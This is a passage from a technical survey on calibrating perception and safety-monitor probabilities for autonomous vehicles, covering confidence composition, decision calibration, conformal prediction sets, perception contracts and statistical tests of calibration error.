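Another approach starts from a proof that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold, for example that it started in a certain region and moves according to certain equations. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) build one monitor for each assumption and combine their outputs into a single probability that the proof applies. The system is safe whenever the proof applies, so a conservative estimate of this probability is also a conservative estimate of the probability that the system is safe. For the safety estimate to be well calibrated too, a violated assumption must usually lead to a failure.

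When two assumptions must both hold, the obvious way to combine the two monitors' outputs is to multiply them, giving M₁ · M₂. This product is exactly calibrated if each monitor is calibrated, neither output adds information about the other monitor's assumption beyond what that monitor's own output provides, and the assumptions are independent given both outputs. The probability that both assumptions hold is then M₁ · M₂ for every pair of outputs, and this remains true when pairs with the same product are pooled.

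Ruchkin and colleagues work with independence given the product instead. If e₁ and e₂ are the largest calibration errors of the two monitors, they prove that both assumptions hold with probability at least

(x − e₁) · (x − e₂) when the product is x,

counting negative factors as 0. Even for two perfect monitors this promises only 0.64 when the product is 0.8. The bound is looser than it needs to be. Among moments with the same product, a high output of one monitor goes with a low output of the other, and so the product of their averages is at least x. Under the theorem's own conditions that product of averages is the probability that both assumptions hold, so perfect monitors never overstate it. If the outputs are (1, 0.5) half the time and (0.5, 1) the other half, for instance, the averages are both 0.75, and both assumptions hold 56 percent of the time against a product of 0.5.

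If the assumptions are dependent, the product of their probabilities can be lower or higher than the probability that both hold. Suppose each holds 90 percent of the time, so the product is 0.81. If they always fail together, both hold 90 percent of the time and the product is conservative. If they never fail together, both hold only 80 percent of the time and the product is slightly too high. A shared cause of failure is therefore harmless when both assumptions must hold. Ruchkin and colleagues' warning that assuming independence may not be conservative when violations share a cause fits redundant parts, such as two sensors of which only one must work. If each sensor works 90 percent of the time, assuming independence gives 0.99, but the true figure is 0.90 if they always fail together.

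The researchers tested the method in simulation on an underpowered car that must swing back and forth to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The table shows how well the outputs predicted safety after the researchers recalibrated each monitor separately. "Overstatement" is the largest amount by which the estimate exceeded the observed frequency in any bin. A negative value means the estimate was too low in every bin.

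| | Car: ECE | Car: overstatement | Car: AUC | Vehicle: ECE | Vehicle: overstatement | Vehicle: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the starting or current state | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 |
| Monitor of the equations of motion | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 |
| Product squared | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.784 | 0.239 | −0.044 | 0.821 |
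| Logistic regression on both | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 |

The product performs better than either monitor alone on every measure, but it still overstates safety by about 0.18 in some bins. Squaring it is a crude way to make it more cautious. This works for the underwater vehicle but hardly helps with the car, because the car's overconfidence is in the highest bin, where squaring changes little. Logistic regression performs better overall but needs data from both monitors at once, which loses the advantage of developing them separately.

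### Predicting safety directly from images

One can also estimate the probability of safety without estimating the state. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) trained neural networks to take recent camera images and output the probability that the system will be safe k frames later. They used a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and a small physical car that had to keep to its lane. Some networks predict safety in one pass. Others first forecast the future images, or a compressed version of them, and then predict safety from the forecast.

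The raw probabilities were often poorly calibrated, and recalibration on held-out data greatly improved them. For the simplest network, which works in one pass, ECE fell from 0.139 to 0.009 on the racing car at 180 frames and from 0.739 to 0.006 on the cart pole at 30 frames. On the physical car at 90 frames, it fell from 0.280 to 0.075, and some of the other networks still had an ECE above 0.2 after recalibration.

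The same simple network was uninformative despite its low ECE. When it was used to classify cases as safe or unsafe for the racing car at 180 frames, it classified 54 percent of the unsafe cases as safe.

Mao and colleagues also attach an error bound to each estimate using conformal prediction, which derives bounds from the ranking of past errors. They sort validation cases into bins, draw many random samples from each bin, and measure the gap between each sample's average prediction and the observed frequency of safety. The bound for the bin is the value that 95 percent of these errors do not exceed. On test data, the bounds covered the calibration error 96 to 99 percent of the time, with average widths of 0.09 for the racing car, 0.04 for the cart pole and 0.06 for the physical car. The guarantee applies to the average over a group of cases with similar estimates, not to a single case,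 and requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the validation cases.

The same laboratory later deliberately violated that requirement in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a predictor on a small physical car under normal conditions, then tested it in darkness, with blurred images, with disturbed steering and throttle, and with processing delays. Their recalibration method moves the safety probability closer to 0.5 the worse a neural network trained on normal images reconstructs the current one. It also averages predictions over several slightly altered copies of the image. The average ECE over the four conditions was 0.274 without recalibration, 0.184 with the best existing method and 0.116 with theirs, which is about the same as the 0.121 their method had under normal conditions.

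They had expected to need a separate signal for faults in steering and timing, since these faults do not alter the image itself. But the extra signal made no significant difference to calibration. A car with faulty steering soon leaves its usual path, and its camera then records scenes that were not in the training images.

This route needs no state estimator, table G or independence assumption, so it avoids the gap in the theorem. But there is no reason to expect its estimates to be conservative. Moving a probability towards 0.5 is cautious when it lowers a safety estimate of 0.9 but not when it raises one of 0.1, and ECE treats errors in both directions the same. The route also needs many labelled examples of the system being unsafe. These are easy to collect with a toy car that crosses a line on the floor, but recorded road data rarely contain safety violations, which is partly why Mao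 and colleagues chose their test systems instead.

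## Why do decisions depend on calibrated probabilities?

A car usually has to act before it knows the state of the lane. The best action depends on how probable each state is and how bad each mistake would be, so a car with wrong probabilities can choose badly even if it judges the severity of each mistake correctly. Errors in the probabilities affect a decision only when they change which action the car chooses, so a small error can double the expected loss while a large one can have no effect.

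### The expected-cost rule

Suppose that braking always prevents a collision but has a loss of 1, from delay and discomfort, whether or not there is an obstacle. Driving on has a loss of 0 if the lane is clear and 50 if there is an obstacle. If the probability of an obstacle is p, driving on has an expected loss of 50p, so the car should brake when 50p is greater than 1, or p is greater than 0.02. A car that acted on the most probable state instead would drive on even when the probability of an obstacle was 0.4.

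The same reasoning covers any number of states and actions. If c(a, s) is the cost of action a in state s, the expected cost of a under belief b is

Σ b(s) · c(a, s), summed over all states s,

and the expected-cost rule is to take the action for which this is lowest.

Suppose the estimator gives an obstacle a probability of 0.005 in situations where one is present 4 percent of the time. The car calculates an expected loss of 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 for driving on, which is less than the loss of 1 for braking, so it drives on. The average loss is actually 0.04 × 50 = 2, twice that of braking, although the probability and the frequency differ by only 0.035. If the estimator gives 0.5 where the frequency is 0.9, the difference is 0.4, but the error adds no loss because the car brakes either way.

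Let q be the true frequency of obstacles among the moments with stated probability p. The error is harmless if p and q are on the same side of 0.02, but it adds an average loss of 50 × |q − 0.02| per moment if they are on opposite sides. In their survey of calibration theory, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) derive the same pattern for threshold decisions in general, where the only errors that matter are those that move the probability across the threshold.

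An average over all moments can hide such errors. Suppose the error just described (0.005 instead of 0.04) affects 500 of 10,000 moments and the estimator is calibrated at the rest. Its ECE is then 0.05 × 0.035 = 0.00175, lower than that of the best water-tank monitor. Yet the car hits about 20 obstacles at those 500 moments, when the estimator's probabilities implied two or three. Another estimator, which gives 0.5 instead of 0.9 at a quarter of all moments, has an ECE of 0.1, but its errors cause no loss under these costs. The ECE does limit the loss per moment to at most 50 times the average gap, but it gives little indication of how far below that limit the loss is.

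### Acting on a fully calibrated belief

Under full calibration, the expected-cost rule is the best policy that uses only the belief, whatever the costs are. To prove this, we can group the moments by belief. A policy that uses only the belief must take the same action throughout the group with belief q, or choose at random with the same odds. Because the beliefs are calibrated, s is the true state at a fraction q(s) of these moments, so the average cost of action a is Σ q(s) · c(a, s), which is what the car calculated. The rule picks the action with the lowest average cost, so no other such policy does better in this group. The same holds for every group, so none does better overall.

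In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call the two halves of this result "no surprises" and "no regrets". "No surprises" means that the average loss is what the decision-maker expected, and "no regrets" means that no other way of using the predictions would have given a lower average loss.

For two states, Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that an estimator must be calibrated if trusting it is the best policy for all costs. Their proof uses a decision in which the action is to announce a number a, and the cost is (a − y)², where y is 1 if the lane is blocked and 0 if it is clear. Someone who trusts the estimator announces p, its probability that the lane is blocked. The best announcement is q, how often the lane is actually blocked when the estimator outputs p, and announcing p instead adds (p − q)² to the average cost. Trusting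 the estimator is therefore the best policy for this decision only if p equals q for every p it outputs.

The result does not cover a planner that also uses the camera image, which may do better than one that uses only the belief. It also assumes that the decision-maker minimizes average loss and that the loss depends only on the action and the current state, which leaves out any effect of the action on later observations.

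### A calibrated estimator can still be expensive

Even the best policy that uses only the belief can perform poorly if the belief contains little information. On the earlier road, where 100 of 1,000 moments have an obstacle, the blind estimator always reports the base rate of 0.10 as the probability of an obstacle, so the car brakes at every moment. The table compares this estimator with others, including two cameras introduced here, under the braking costs.

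| Estimator | Probability of an obstacle | Calibrated | Cost over 1,000 moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 0.10 always | yes | 1,000 |
| Crude radar | 0.40 at 200 moments, 0.025 at 800 | yes | 1,000 |
| Camera | 0.48 at 200 moments, 0.005 at 800 | yes | 400 |
| Overconfident camera | 0.90 at 200 moments, 0.001 at 800 | no | 400 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1 at 100 moments, 0 at 900 | yes | 100 |

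With the camera, the car brakes 200 times and hits the 4 obstacles among the other 800 moments, for a total loss of 200 + 4 × 50 = 400. The overconfident camera sorts the moments into the same two groups, and its errors don't move any probability across the braking threshold, so its loss is the same. Although it is badly calibrated, its loss is still far lower than that from using the base rates.

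The radar provides more information than the base rates, but this doesn't lower the total cost here because both of its probabilities are above the threshold of 0.02. If a collision cost 30 instead of 50, the threshold would be 0.033. The car would then drive on when there was no echo, and the total cost would be 200 + 20 × 30 = 800, compared with 1,000 using the base rates. If one calibrated estimator is more refined than another, in DeGroot and Fienberg's sense, using it never leads to a higher cost, because one can always degrade its beliefs to imitate the other. The amount it saves depends on the costs assigned to the outcomes and actions.

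### Decisions that need only part of the belief

Per-state calibration is enough for decisions that depend only on the probability of one state. Suppose a car is deciding whether to sound its horn, and the loss depends only on whether a person is in the lane. The proof above still holds if the car groups moments by the probability of "person" alone. The braking example is also of this kind if hitting a vehicle and hitting a person incur the same loss. Unlike full calibration, this guarantees only that the rule is the best among policies that use that one probability. A policy that uses the whole belief may do better, since the other probabilities can show whether that one is too high or too low, as in the six-belief table.

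When losses differ across three states, per-state calibration can lead to the wrong action, for the same reason that it misled the safety monitor. Suppose driving on has a loss of 10 if there is a vehicle and 20 if there is a person, and stopping has a loss of 5.5. With belief F from the table, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the expected loss of driving on is 3 + 2 = 5, so the car drives on. But the true frequencies are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so the expected loss is actually 4 + 2 = 6, and stopping would have been better.

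*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) matches each strength of calibration to a family of decisions. Top-state calibration corresponds to naming the state or answering "I don't know", where every wrong name incurs the same loss and abstaining incurs a fixed loss. A perception system that either labels the lane or hands control to a human fits this case only if mistaking a person for a clear lane is no worse than mistaking a clear lane for a person. Per-state calibration corresponds to declaring one state present or absent, or abstaining, where the loss from each choice depends only on whether that state is the true one. Full calibration corresponds to decisions with any loss function.

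### Decision calibration

Zhao and colleagues' own proposal, decision calibration, starts from the decisions. Choose a collection of cost functions that users of the estimator might have. Each has its own expected-cost rule. The estimator is decision calibrated for the collection if, for every cost function c in it and every rule d that belongs to some cost function in it with the same actions,

average of Σ b(s) · c(d(b), s) = average of c(d(b), x),

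where x is the true state. The left side is the cost that one would predict from the beliefs alone, and the right side is the cost that the rule really incurs.

The definition has two consequences. The first is accurate loss estimation, which means users can calculate the average loss from their decisions in advance. A hospital can do this before it learns which patients were ill, which it may never learn for all of them. The second is that users cannot gain by switching to a rule that belongs to another loss function in the collection. A user's own rule minimizes predicted loss at every belief, so its predicted loss is no higher than the other rule's. Since predicted loss equals real loss for both rules, its real loss is no higher either.

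Decision calibration needs much less data than full calibration when there are few actions. A cost function with K actions divides the possible beliefs into at most K regions, with one action in each. Within a region, only the average error matters. The braking costs give two regions, above and below 0.02, so there are only two comparisons to make, however many different beliefs the estimator reports. If the costs are unknown, the test must cover every possible division into K regions. But expected costs are weighted sums of the probabilities, so the boundaries between regions are flat, which restricts the divisions enough to test them all with one dataset. Zhao and colleagues prove that the required number of samples grows only polynomially with the number of actions, the number of states and the inverse of the tolerated error.

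This saving requires a positive tolerance. With zero tolerance, decision calibration for all two-action loss functions would equal full calibration, because errors that cancel exactly on each side of every flat boundary must be zero at every belief. A positive tolerance allows small errors at many rare beliefs, as long as they don't add up to a large total over the beliefs that lead to the same action.

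Zhao and colleagues also give an algorithm that searches for the division with the largest errors, shifts the predictions in each region by the average error there, and repeats. They tested it on a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories with about 90 percent accuracy. In one example, where a hospital decides whether to treat, real losses were generally much greater than predicted before the adjustment and almost matched the predictions afterwards. Over 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions, about five rounds of adjustment reduced the gap between predicted and real loss by more than Dirichlet calibration, an established recalibration method, did. The real loss from the decisions fell only slightly, and accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in up to 1,000 classes, the gap also shrank, though by less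 when there were more classes. These experiments support the first guarantee better than they show a benefit to the decisions. Random loss functions also represent real ones poorly, because in real ones a few mistakes are often far worse than the rest.

An estimator can be decision-calibrated for a single cost function even when another policy would do better. Suppose that when the estimator's probability of an obstacle is below the braking threshold, it is 0.008 half the time and 0.018 the other half, and the true frequencies are 0.025 and 0.001, respectively. The predicted probabilities and the true frequencies both average 0.013, so the estimator passes. But a car that braked whenever the estimator output 0.008 would reduce its expected cost by 0.25 each time.

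Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, show that someone who does not know those frequencies cannot count on doing better. They look for the policy that does best in the worst case consistent with the calibration guarantee. Under decision calibration, that policy is to act as if the forecast were correct. The guarantee fixes this policy's average loss, so the loss is the same in every case consistent with the guarantee. In one of those cases every forecast is exactly right, and no other policy has a lower average loss in that case.

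For weaker guarantees, the most cautious policy can differ from trusting the forecast. For example, if an estimator is calibrated only on average within each bin, the most cautious policy is to act on the bin's average. Kiyani and colleagues tested a cautious policy of this general kind on neural networks that predict house prices and demand for rental bikes. On the bike data, its average payoff under ordinary conditions was 0.463, compared with 0.474 for trusting the forecast. When they chose outcomes to hurt the trusting policy as much as the guarantee allowed, the cautious policy averaged 0.412, compared with 0.393 for the trusting policy.

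They also describe earlier work by Rothblum and Yona on how to act on a probability that may be wrong by up to a known amount. Their criterion is to minimize the worst-case regret. In the braking example, if probabilities can be off by up to 0.035, the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.04 when the stated one is 0.005. Driving on could then cost up to 1 more than braking, and braking could cost up to 1 more than driving on. Because these worst-case regrets are equal at 0.005, the car should brake above that threshold, which is a quarter of the original one.

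Decision calibration becomes harder when the outcome is a continuous quantity, such as the exact distance to an obstacle, and the loss is not a simple weighted sum. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* that the number of samples needed to test it can then grow with the number of features needed to describe the losses. This dependence disappears if decision-makers respond smoothly, choosing lower-loss actions with higher probability instead of always choosing the one with the lowest loss. For a finite list of states, expected loss is always a weighted sum of the state probabilities, so this difficulty does not arise.

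### Measuring miscalibration by what it costs

Hu and Wu proposed in 2024 to measure miscalibration directly as lost payoff. Their calibration decision loss is the most that anyone could lose by trusting the predictions, compared with the best other use of them, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It applies to two states. Gopalan and Hu's survey gives its relation to the exact, unbinned ECE:

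ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 · ECE.

Predictors with the same ECE can have very different decision losses. A predictor that always gives 0.5 when the frequency is 0.55 has an ECE of 0.05 and a decision loss of 0.10, because with a threshold at 0.5, every prediction leads to the wrong decision. Another predictor spreads its probabilities evenly between 0.05 and 1, and each is 0.05 too high. Its ECE is also 0.05, but its decision loss is below 0.003, because any one threshold causes wrong decisions only for the few predictions just above it.

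However, no finite sample is enough to estimate this loss in general. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a perfectly calibrated predictor whose probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Every prediction in a sample is different, so a policy chosen in hindsight could match each one to the outcome that followed it. On the number-announcing decision, this policy beats the honest one by at least 1/9, however large the sample. So no measure can both limit the losses of everyone who trusts the exact predictions and approach zero on samples from calibrated predictors.

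Comparing the trusting policy with fewer alternatives can make the loss possible to estimate. Gopalan and colleagues show that this works if the alternatives are limited to adjustments that never reverse the order of the predictions, a condition most recalibration methods meet. The loss remains impossible to estimate if all smooth adjustments are allowed, which is surprising because smoothness makes other calibration measures easy to estimate. A comparison limited to order-preserving adjustments would miss the flaw in the 0.008 and 0.018 example, where the predictions are in the wrong order.

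Bairaktari and colleagues keep all the alternatives but have the decision-maker round each probability randomly to a grid and act on the rounded value. They construct a measure that bounds the loss up to a factor of 4 and whose sampling error shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the sample size. Cutting the error to a quarter takes roughly 16 times as much data, compared with 64 times for the best earlier measures with the same guarantee.

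Guarantees that cover all decisions are weak when rare mistakes carry very large penalties. In the braking example, penalties run from 0 to 50, so a value of 0.01 on the new measure guarantees only that the car loses no more than 4 × 0.01 × 50 = 2 per moment, while the penalty for braking all the time is 1. Lowering the guarantee to 0.05 would require a value of 0.00025 and a sample in the tens of millions. But if obstacles are present at about 1 percent of the moments below the threshold, 10,000 independent labelled moments below the threshold are enough to estimate the average penalty for driving on with a standard error of 0.05. Engineers who know the penalties should therefore test the decision that the car will make.

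### Sets instead of probabilities

Some researchers think that perception should output a set of possible states instead of a probability for each. The best-known method, conformal prediction, uses labelled examples to build sets that contain the true state with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. A poor model produces larger sets, but the guarantee still holds provided that the new cases and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

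*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) argues that calibrated probabilities are the right output for people who want the best average result, and that sets of possible states are right for people who want a result they can rely on with high probability. If people in the second group know only that the set contains the true state 95 percent of the time, their best policy is to choose the action with the best worst case across the states in the set. The paper also proves that, with suitably designed sets, this policy does as well for them as one chosen with full knowledge of the probabilities. In practice, the method builds the sets from a model's estimated probabilities, so better probabilities still lead to better decisions.

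Decision-makers who want the best result they can guarantee with a set probability are called risk-averse, but the term can mislead when disasters are rare. Suppose an obstacle has a probability of 0.04 and the driver wants the best result that is 95 percent certain. Driving on causes no loss with probability 0.96, so it beats braking by this standard, even though its expected loss is twice as high. The standard ignores how bad the remaining 5 percent of cases are. The driver would need a coverage level of at least 98 percent here, a number found by comparing the losses. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead looks for the sets and decisions with the lowest expected loss in the worst case that the coverage guarantee allows.

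Coverage is also an average over all moments, whereas calibration must hold among the moments with a given output. Suppose coverage is 95 percent and the set contains only "clear" at a fifth of all moments. If all the misses fall at those moments, an obstacle is present at a quarter of them. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also points out that a set gives no quantitative assessment of risk. A set containing "clear" and "person" leads to the same action whether the probability of a person is 0.4 or 0.001.

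A perception contract specifies which outputs a perception system inside a control loop may produce. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it as a map from each true state to a set of permitted outputs, with two conditions. The real perception system must always produce an output in the set, in every environment considered, and the controller must keep the system safe for any output in the set. If both conditions hold, the system stays safe, and this can be proved without probabilities.

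The true state is unknown while a car is driving, so Miao and colleagues work backward from an output to the states that could have produced it, and let the controller act on the riskiest. They tested this correction on 45 simulated cruise control scenarios, in different kinds of weather, in which the original system violated safety. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them and increased the time to complete those scenarios by 2.8 percent on average. In the other 12, the set of possible states, which a neural network had learned from data, was not fully reliable.

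This is the main weakness of contracts for learned perception. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of automatic aircraft landing, accepts that real perception is unlikely to conform perfectly to a contract and estimates from samples how often it does. This reintroduces probability, as the chance that the contract fails. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines the two approaches. It uses conformal prediction to bound the perception error, then computes every state the system could reach with errors within that bound.

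Probabilities are better than sets for someone, such as a fleet operator, who makes the same kind of decision many times, knows the costs and cares about the total. They are also better when one estimator serves several users, because each user can apply a different threshold to the same probabilities, whereas a set is built for one coverage level. Sets are more useful to an engineer who needs a bound on the perception error to prove that a controller stays within limits. They also suit an operator who has agreed to a maximum failure rate but cannot assign a cost to a failure.

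## How is calibration measured and tested?

Testing whether a state estimator is calibrated requires a log of the probabilities it output and the corresponding true states. The true states have to come from another source, such as a simulator, a better sensor or people who label images. Calibration is defined in terms of frequencies, but each moment has only one true state, so the tester has to group moments together to calculate them. Errors can cancel out within large groups, and small groups can show apparent errors that are due to chance.

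### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability, so the points of a calibrated estimator lie near the diagonal. Most estimators rarely output the same probability twice, so testers divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and plot one point per bin. Lane advises placing the point at the average probability in the bin instead of at the bin's centre, since the probabilities may cluster at one end.

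Suppose an estimator gives the following probabilities that the lane is blocked at 200 independent moments.

| Bin | Moments | Average probability | Times blocked | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 100 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 40 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
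| 0.8 to 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) weights the gap in each bin by that bin's share of the moments:

ECE = Σ (nⱼ / N) · |oⱼ − pⱼ|, summed over all bins j,

where nⱼ is the number of moments in bin j, N is the total, oⱼ is the observed frequency and pⱼ is the average probability. In the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.045.

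With three or more states, the result depends on which strength of calibration is tested. For top-state calibration, the tester bins predictions by their highest probability and compares that probability with how often the top state is true. For per-state calibration, *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (Mortier, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that averages the ECEs of the individual states. For full calibration, the tester must group beliefs that are similar across all states. Vaicenavicius and colleagues draw such bins for three states inside a triangle, with an arrow from the average belief in each bin to the observed frequencies. They had to merge ten classes into three groups to draw this diagram for an image-classification network.

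### How chance inflates the error

The ECE of a perfectly calibrated estimator is almost never zero. Suppose a bin holds 50 independent moments, and at each one the estimator gives "blocked" a probability of 0.5, which is also the true probability. The lane will rarely be blocked at exactly 25 of them. The count will be off by 2.8 on average, which makes an average gap of 0.056 between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. Because the ECE uses absolute values, a count that is too high in one bin does not cancel a count that is too low in another.

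By the same calculation, a perfectly calibrated estimator would have an average ECE of 0.042 over the 200 moments in the table if every moment in a bin had exactly the bin's average probability. The observed ECE of 0.045 is therefore hardly any evidence of miscalibration, even though the two highest bins look overconfident by 0.10.

The inflation shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of moments. A bin needs about 1,600 moments instead of 50 to bring the average chance gap at a probability of 0.5 down from 0.056 to 0.01. Using fewer bins also reduces the inflation, but wide bins can understate the error. If the lane is blocked 55 percent of the time when the estimator gives 0.45, and 45 percent of the time when it gives 0.55, a bin from 0.4 to 0.6 with equal numbers of both shows no gap. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically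 Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, point out that a fixed set of bins gives a lower bound on the true error, apart from chance, and that no default number of bins suits every dataset.

An ECE is hard to interpret without the number of moments and the bins used to compute it. Comparing two estimators by their ECEs is also risky if one was tested on less data, because that one will tend to look worse.

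### Scores that reward honest probabilities

One can also grade each belief directly against the true state, without bins, by using a scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if an estimator gets the best average score by reporting the true frequencies. The two most common proper rules are the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true state. Lower is better for both.

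A proper score mixes calibration with informativeness, but in a way that one can take apart. Let y be 1 if the lane is blocked and 0 if it is clear, and let q be the frequency of "blocked" among the moments with stated probability p. The average Brier score among those moments is

q · (1 − p)² + (1 − q) · p² = (p − q)² + q · (1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero if the estimator is calibrated. The second does not depend on p and is smallest when q is close to 0 or 1, so an estimator scores better if it sorts the moments into groups with very different frequencies. Statisticians call this second term refinement. The log loss splits the same way. Its calibration term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true frequencies and the belief, q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), and its refinement term is the entropy of the true frequencies.

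The estimators from the braking example show why the total alone says little about calibration.

| Estimator | Calibration error | Remainder | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| Crude radar | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.0675 |
| Camera | 0 | 0.0539 | 0.0539 |
| Overconfident camera | 0.0353 | 0.0539 | 0.0892 |

The base rates and the overconfident camera have almost the same Brier score, but under the braking costs, the base rates led to a total cost of 1,000 and the camera to 400.

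The two scores also weight errors differently. The overconfident camera outputs 0.90 where the frequency is 0.48, and 0.001 where the frequency is 0.005. The second error makes up 0.04 percent of the calibration term in the Brier score but about 3 percent of the one in the log loss. The log loss is therefore the better choice for an engineer who worries about obstacles to which the estimator gives very low probabilities. It becomes infinite if the estimator gives a probability of zero to a state that then occurs.

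Splitting a score still requires the frequency q for each belief, so the problem of how to group beliefs comes up again. Popordanoska and colleagues replace bins with a weighted average. For each moment, they estimate the frequencies from all the other moments, giving more weight to those with similar beliefs. For any proper score that is smooth enough, the bias of their estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the number of moments. But they note that the method depends heavily on how well this weighting works when there are many states.

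### Tests against chance

A hypothesis test estimates how often a calibrated estimator would show an error at least as large as the observed one. Vaicenavicius and colleagues developed a way to do this with almost any measure of error. To test with the ECE, the tester keeps the beliefs, draws a new "true" state for each moment at random from the belief itself, and computes the ECE of this artificial log, in which the beliefs are correct by construction. Repeating this a thousand times gives the distribution of ECEs that chance alone produces for these beliefs. The p-value is the share of these ECEs that are at least as large as the real one.

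For the table of 200 moments, the p-value is about 0.4, so the test gives no reason to doubt the estimator's calibration. The inflation of the ECE does not bias the test because it affects the artificial logs as much as the real one. Mortier and colleagues also describe the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which squares the gap in each bin, scales it by the expected value and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution. It is quicker but applies only to per-state calibration.

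A test can find only the errors that its measure responds to. If the measure is the per-state ECE, the six-belief estimator passes no matter how much data is used. The kernel test of Widmann and colleagues addresses this by testing full calibration, without bins. The residual at each moment is a list with 1 for the true state and 0 for the others, minus the belief. If the estimator is fully calibrated, the residuals average to zero among the moments with any given belief. Otherwise, moments with similar beliefs tend to have residuals that point the same way.

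To measure this tendency, the tester takes every pair of moments, multiplies the two residuals entry by entry, and adds up the products. The tester then multiplies this sum by a kernel, a measure of similarity that is large when the two beliefs are similar and small when they are not. The test statistic is the average over all pairs, which estimates the squared kernel calibration error. Its expected value is exactly zero for a fully calibrated estimator, so it does not have the upward bias of the ECE. Widmann and colleagues prove that, for a suitable class of kernels, the kernel calibration error itself is zero only if the estimator is fully calibrated.

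In the six-belief table, the average residual is (0.1, −0.1, 0) for beliefs A, D and E and (−0.1, 0.1, 0) for B, C and F. Two moments with belief A contribute 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 on average, while a moment with A and one with C contribute −0.02. If the kernel counts only pairs with the same belief, the statistic averages 0.02 / 6 = 0.0033. If the kernel treats all beliefs as similar, the positive and negative pairs cancel, so the statistic averages zero and the test can't detect the miscalibration. The choice of kernel thus affects the test in much the same way as the width of the bins.

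Using all pairs of moments takes time proportional to the square of the number of moments. Widmann and colleagues also give a version that uses each moment in only one pair, which is much faster but noisier. They derive limits on the p-value that hold for any estimator and any data distribution but are usually loose. They also derive sharper approximations of the p-value for large samples.

### What passing a test means

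If a test does not reject calibration, the data are compatible with a calibrated estimator, but they may be equally compatible with a badly calibrated one. Suppose an estimator gives a probability of 0.5 that a lane is blocked at each of 50 independent moments, when the true frequency is 0.6. A test at the usual 5 percent level will miss this error about three times in four. A confidence interval shows how uncertain the frequency remains. If the lane is blocked at 25 of the 50 moments, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.64. The observed frequency matches the stated probability exactly, but the interval is too wide to support a safety argument that needs the true frequency to be within 0.05 of that probability.

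With enough data, a test can reject an estimator whose error hardly matters for most decisions. Over a million independent moments, for example, a frequency of 0.502 differs from 0.5 by four standard deviations. Lane observes that real data never match a theoretical distribution exactly, so a large enough sample will always lead to rejection. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) therefore proposes ranking models by the size of their error instead of testing each one against perfection. Its measure estimates the distribution of true classes for each belief and compares it with the belief. The measure is less sensitive than the ECE to how often a model gives each belief, and it ranked models more consistently in the paper's experiments.

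An estimator can pass a calibration test even if its beliefs differ from the true probability of each state given all the sensor data. Mortier and colleagues call calibration only a necessary condition for matching those probabilities, and even an estimator that always outputs each state's base rate meets it.

### Why full calibration is so hard to test

The six-belief estimator's miscalibration is easy to detect because its beliefs repeat. About 200 independent moments are usually enough to show that the observed frequencies for each belief don't match its probabilities. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) proves that in general the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of states, even if the tester only has to distinguish a perfectly calibrated predictor from one that is far from calibrated.

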